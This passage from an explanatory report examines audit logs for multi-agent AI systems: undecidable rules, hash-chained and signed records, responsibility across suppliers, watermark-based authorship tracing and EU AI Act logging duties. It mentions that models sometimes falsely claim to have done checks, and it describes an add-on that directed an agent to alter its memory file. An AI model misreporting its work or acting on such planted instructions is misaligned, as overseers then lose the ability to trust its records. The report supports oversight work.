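Nian and colleagues give indirect evidence that current systems fall short. They scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security issues, 64% of which concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a model. They reason that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not measure the records, and its count may include many false alarms. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, the scanner classified 615 of its 680 findings as probably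 false.

### Rules that the records cannot settle

Some rules are simple enough for software to check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". An auditor who applies such a rule to a record may find that the system followed it, that the system broke it, or that the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. Nian and colleagues call the rule *undecidable* in the last case.

Suppose the shop has the rule "send no refusal unless the verifier saw the order record". To check it, an auditor needs to know what the verifier received in step 7. Suppose the log contains the database's reply, both specialists' reports, the verifier's approval and the email, but not the verifier's input. Two different runs would produce this log:

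- The orchestrator forwarded the order record, and the verifier overlooked the defect. The system followed the rule.
- The orchestrator forwarded only its conclusion, and the verifier approved it. The system broke the rule.

No number of further entries about the other steps would distinguish the two runs. A note from the verifier that it had "checked the order record" would not be enough either, because models sometimes claim to have done things they did not do.

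Nian and colleagues prove a general result: a rule is undecidable if it depends on information missing from every step that could have supplied it. The information must be missing from every such step because a record of just one can sometimes settle the question. If the database kept its own log and it showed that the verifier had looked up the order, the auditor could conclude that the system followed the rule. But if the log contained no such lookup, the auditor could not conclude that the system broke the rule, because the orchestrator might have forwarded the record.

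For the incomplete log above, four rules could have these results:

| Rule | Information needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send no refusal without the verifier's approval | The approval, the email and their order | Followed |
| Reply only to the customer who asked | The sender of the request and the recipient of the email | Followed |
| Mention the condition of the goods in every policy question | The text of the question in step 5 | Broken |
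| Send no refusal unless the verifier saw the order record | The verifier's input | Undecidable |

Three of the four rules, or 75%, are decidable. Nian and colleagues use this share to measure policy checkability, but it counts all rules equally, and the undecidable one may be the most important.

If a log is missing an input, nobody can add it afterward, so developers have to find such gaps before release. One way is to write down the rules, produce a test run that follows and a test run that breaks each one, and check that the logs show which run broke the rule.

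Following a decidable rule can still fail to protect the customer. In the first of the two runs above, the shop followed its rule but wrongly refused the refund. Other rules, such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", require judgment. Nian and colleagues leave open which rules an auditor could check mechanically.

### Detecting altered records

The shop has an interest in the outcome of the audit, and it also holds the log. An employee who deleted "reported defective" from the database's reply would make the refusal look correct. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection against this:

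| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0. None | Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign |
| 1. Append-only | The software doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography links them |
| 2. Hash-chained | Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so a change breaks the links that follow |
| 3. Signed | Digital signatures let an outsider check the records without relying on the system that produced them |

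Most systems are at the bottom of this scale. Of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two had cryptographic protection or another way to reveal changes. The Aegis gate described earlier reaches level 3.

A hash chain relies on a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding another text with the same one is practically impossible. The hash of each entry covers its own text and the hash of the entry before it:

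hash₁ = H(text₁)
hash₂ = H(text₂, hash₁)
hash₃ = H(text₃, hash₂)

Here is a chain of three entries from the refund case. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database returned "34 days old, reported defective" | none | 9c1e |
| 2 | Records specialist reported "34 days old" | 9c1e | 47ab |
| 3 | System sent the refusal | 47ab | e203 |

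If someone deletes "reported defective" from entry 1, the entry's text produces a different hash, say 5d70, and an auditor who recalculates it will find that it doesn't match 9c1e. The forger could replace 9c1e with 5d70 in entry 1, but entry 2 still contains 9c1e. Changing that too gives entry 2 a new hash, which doesn't match the one recorded in entry 3.

A forger who recalculates all three entries gets a chain with no broken links, but the final hash changes, say from e203 to b94c. To notice this, the auditor has to know that the original chain ended in e203. A signature on the final hash can establish this, provided the forger doesn't have the signing key. But a shop that holds its own key can rebuild the chain and sign it again, so it is safer for the shop to send the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. This also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end,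 which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

An unbroken chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Entry 2 accurately records the specialist's report, but the report is incomplete and misleading, and signing the entry doesn't change that. If the software had cut "reported defective" from the database's reply before recording it, the chain would protect the shortened version. An event that the software never recorded leaves no broken link either. In the OpenClaw scan, Nian and colleagues found a skill, or add-on, whose instructions directed the agent to change a memory file affecting its later behavior. A signed log of tool calls would not reveal such a change if the agent made it without a logged tool call.

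Signing an old log also has limited use. If the shop signs its records only when the agency asks for them, the signature shows that nobody changed them after that day, but not whether anyone changed them in the three months before.

### Responsibility across several companies

Responsibility often passes from a user to an agent, then to an add-on, a tool and finally an outside service. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses another company's add-on to call a service that returns sensitive data. The log records only the second agent's call. An auditor can tell which component made the call, but not which one started the task or why the second agent used that add-on.

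It may even be unclear which user started the chain. Nian and colleagues cite research on agents that serve several users from shared storage, in which the agent applied one user's material to another's task even though no one had attacked the system.

In the refund case, suppose an outside firm runs the records specialist. Whether the shop or the firm is more responsible for the omission depends on three texts:

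| Shop's request | Database's reply | Firm's report | Who is probably responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How old is the order?" | "34 days old, reported defective" | "34 days old" | The shop, which asked for too little |
| "Send the full order record" | "34 days old, reported defective" | "34 days old" | The firm, which left out part of the record |
| "Send the full order record" | "34 days old" | "34 days old" | Whoever maintains the database |

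The second and third rows can look the same in the shop's records because the firm may have the only copy of the database's reply. Nian and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, since several companies may each hold part of a trace, with different protections, and may be unwilling to show each other their parts in full.

The chain alone also doesn't establish who is to blame. It shows who asked whom to do something, but in the refund case the verifier also contributed to the failure, and it may belong to yet another company. Nian and colleagues propose recording a network of influences instead of a single chain when several components cause an outcome together. An auditor would still need the contracts to determine what each company had agreed to check.

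Signed delegation tokens, which South, Marro and colleagues proposed for agents in 2025, can make part of the chain easier to verify. According to Nian and colleagues' summary of the proposal, each token carries a machine-readable policy about what an agent may do. In the refund case, the shop could give the records firm a token that permits it to read one order for ten minutes. If the firm kept the token, it could later prove that the shop had authorized the lookup. But the token would record only the authorization, so it wouldn't show what the database returned or what the firm left out.

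### When the logs are missing

Sometimes an auditor has only the final text, for example because someone copied it into an email or a company deleted the logs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes *implicit execution tracing*, which marks each agent's text while the agent is writing so that an auditor can later recover who wrote which part.

Every agent has a secret key. Before the agent's model picks its next token, the software slightly raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding text. After a particular word, one agent's key might raise the score of "order" and lower that of "purchase", and another's might do the reverse. A single word reveals almost nothing, but over dozens of words, the tokens whose scores were raised appear in the agent's text more often than chance would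 predict.

The auditor has a register of all the keys and proceeds as follows:

1. For each token in the text, calculate how strongly each agent's key favored it.
2. Average these scores over a window of 64 tokens, and move the window along the text.
3. Look for places where the difference between the best-scoring agent and the runner-up shifts, since these are probably boundaries between authors.
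4. Assign each segment to the agent with the highest score.

The researchers tested this with four to six agents connected in a chain, a star or a tree. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The table compares these results with those of other methods.

| Method | Tokens assigned correctly |
|---|---|
| Implicit execution tracing | 82–87% |
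| Two existing watermarks, with a separate key for each agent | 74–84% |
| Statistical comparison with a prototype of each agent's text, no marks | 73–77% |
| GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek-V3.1 reads the text, no marks | 19–32% |

The marks clearly help, but their advantage over the best method without marks is 5 to 12 percentage points, much smaller than their advantage over the language models. The researchers found no significant loss of accuracy on arithmetic and grade-school math, but with 100 problems in each test, they could have missed a small loss.

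The marks also survive some editing. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders made almost no difference. Translating the text into French and back lowered token accuracy by at most 2.4 points, while translating it into Chinese and back lowered it by more than 5. In both translation tests, the researchers gave the method the true boundaries between segments, so an auditor who had to find them might do worse. Heavier rewriting gradually removes the marks. The method also requires all the agents' operators to cooperate. The researchers did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the marks or forge another agent's.

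Another experiment tested whether the recovered names help identify the agent responsible for a failure, which is harder than identifying the agent that wrote a passage. The researchers removed all agent names from failed runs in the Who&When benchmark and had Llama 3.1 8B look for the responsible agent using three procedures.

| Transcript | Correct agent found |
|---|---|
| Complete, with names | 33–54% |
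| Names removed, then recovered from the marks | 21.5–24.5% |
| Names removed, no marks | 0–4% |

The last row is close to zero largely because a transcript without names gives the judge no name to choose. The middle row is a real improvement, but more than three-quarters of the answers are wrong, so they could at most suggest where an investigator should look first. A stronger judge might do better, since this one often failed even with the original names.

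The marks would help little in the refund case. The report "34 days old" is far shorter than the 64-token window. If the orchestrator wrote the refusal email in its own words, the marks would correctly identify it as the author, but they would not show that the information in the email came from the records specialist.

Marks in text also don't help when only a list of actions survives. *TRACE* (2026) explains that most of an agent's sampled tokens disappear when software turns its decisions into structured records. Some researchers therefore put the mark in the agent's choices, such as which of several suitable plans it follows. This works only where the agent has a real choice. At many steps only one tool is sensible, and making the agent use another just to leave a mark would harm the task. The company that holds the log could also try to remove the mark, and *TRACE* is designed to resist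 this.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on *high-risk* systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and systems that are part of products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A shop's refund system would normally not be high-risk, but a system with the same design that screened job applications would be. The *provider* is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the *deployer* is the organization that uses it. A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use is both.

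| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and can override or stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

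These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the wording of the four articles unchanged. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses and from August 2, 2028 to the regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Operators of systems made from many parts often replace one of the models, so they will need to know when a replacement counts as a significant change.

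Article 12 of the EU AI Act states the purpose of the logs but specifies little about their contents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the system must be able to record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. These include the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it doesn't specifically require logging the messages between components, and it doesn't mention hash chains or signatures. A provider could therefore have a log that appears to meet Article 12 but doesn't let an auditor determine whether the system followed important rules.

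*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading of Article 12 where people and AI share the work. It says the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough, because many failures come from unclear roles, bad delegation or oversight that people did not actually exercise. This is one interpretation of the law, but the refund case shows the practical concern behind it.

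The duty to keep logs is clearer. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* both give a minimum of six months and limit the duty to logs the company controls. Suppose a recruitment company builds an orchestrator that uses one supplier's language model and another supplier's background-check agent. The company must keep its own requests and the replies it received. The background-check agent's internal steps may be recorded only in the logs of that agent's supplier, which neither article requires the company to keep.

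Article 25 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*) deals with part of this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool, service or component built into the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to meet its duties. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. However, a company can often run an open-source tool itself and record its inputs and outputs.

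Nian and colleagues' Auditability Card is a short questionnaire that a buyer could give each supplier before signing these agreements, while the supplier can still change what it records. It covers which actions and phases a system records, which rules an auditor can check, how far back the record traces responsibility, how the system protects its records, and what happens if logs are missing.

Responsibilities can also move between companies. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose. The original provider then has to share documentation and known failures, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A business that builds a recruitment tool from a general-purpose assistant should therefore check the assistant's terms first. *General-Purpose AI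 under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) separates the companies involved into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and examines the documentation and logging requirements where their roles meet.

An auditor needs evidence that human oversight took place. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organizational chart isn't enough. The deployer should be able to name the reviewer and show what that person had the authority to decide, what would trigger an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. If there is no record of what the reviewer saw when they clicked "approve", the auditor can't tell what they were approving, just as when the verifier's input is missing.

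Access for outside auditors depends partly on who made the model. The amended act lets the European Commission's AI Office order access to some systems, appoint independent auditors, and require operators to keep documents. With some exceptions, its authority covers systems developed by the same company or corporate group that made the underlying general-purpose model. It also covers systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, including many that combine models from different suppliers.

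### Privacy and cost

EU data protection law still applies to personal details in the records and can override the six-month minimum. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, removing personal details, encrypting the text or keeping only hashes. They acknowledge that they have not established which of these would leave enough evidence for an audit.

Each method protects privacy by limiting what an auditor can learn. For the rule about the verifier, ordinary code could check whether the order record was in the verifier's input and store only "yes" or "no". An auditor could then tell whether the rule was followed without the record being kept. But the stored answer would not show whether the verifier had received the correct return policy, if an auditor later wanted to know that.

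If a company keeps the full text in a separate store, as OpenTelemetry recommends, it can put only the text's hash in the protected log. An auditor with permission to read the text could confirm that nobody had changed it. If the company deleted the text after six months, the hash would still show that the text had existed, but not what it contained. Someone could guess a short text such as "34 days old" and check the guess against the hash, so the software should add a random secret value to the text before computing the hash.

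The direct costs are easier to estimate. The Aegis gate showed that signing records adds only milliseconds to a tool call. For storage, suppose a company handles 10,000 refund requests a day, each with eight steps and 5,000 tokens of context per step. At about 4 bytes per token, that makes

8 × 5,000 × 4 = 160,000 bytes

per request, or 1.6 gigabytes a day. Six months of records would take up about 290 gigabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $6 a month.

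Storing the records of a research system could cost far more. With 100 steps per run and 200,000 tokens of context at each step, the same number of runs would fill about 146,000 gigabytes in six months and cost about $2,900 a month. Each context contains most of the previous one, so storing only what changed at each step could reduce the total by a factor of up to about 100.

The larger expense is probably paying staff to control access to the records, answer requests to delete personal data and investigate complaints. Nian and colleagues do not measure this cost. Keeping full text only for consequential runs, as suggested earlier, would reduce it too.
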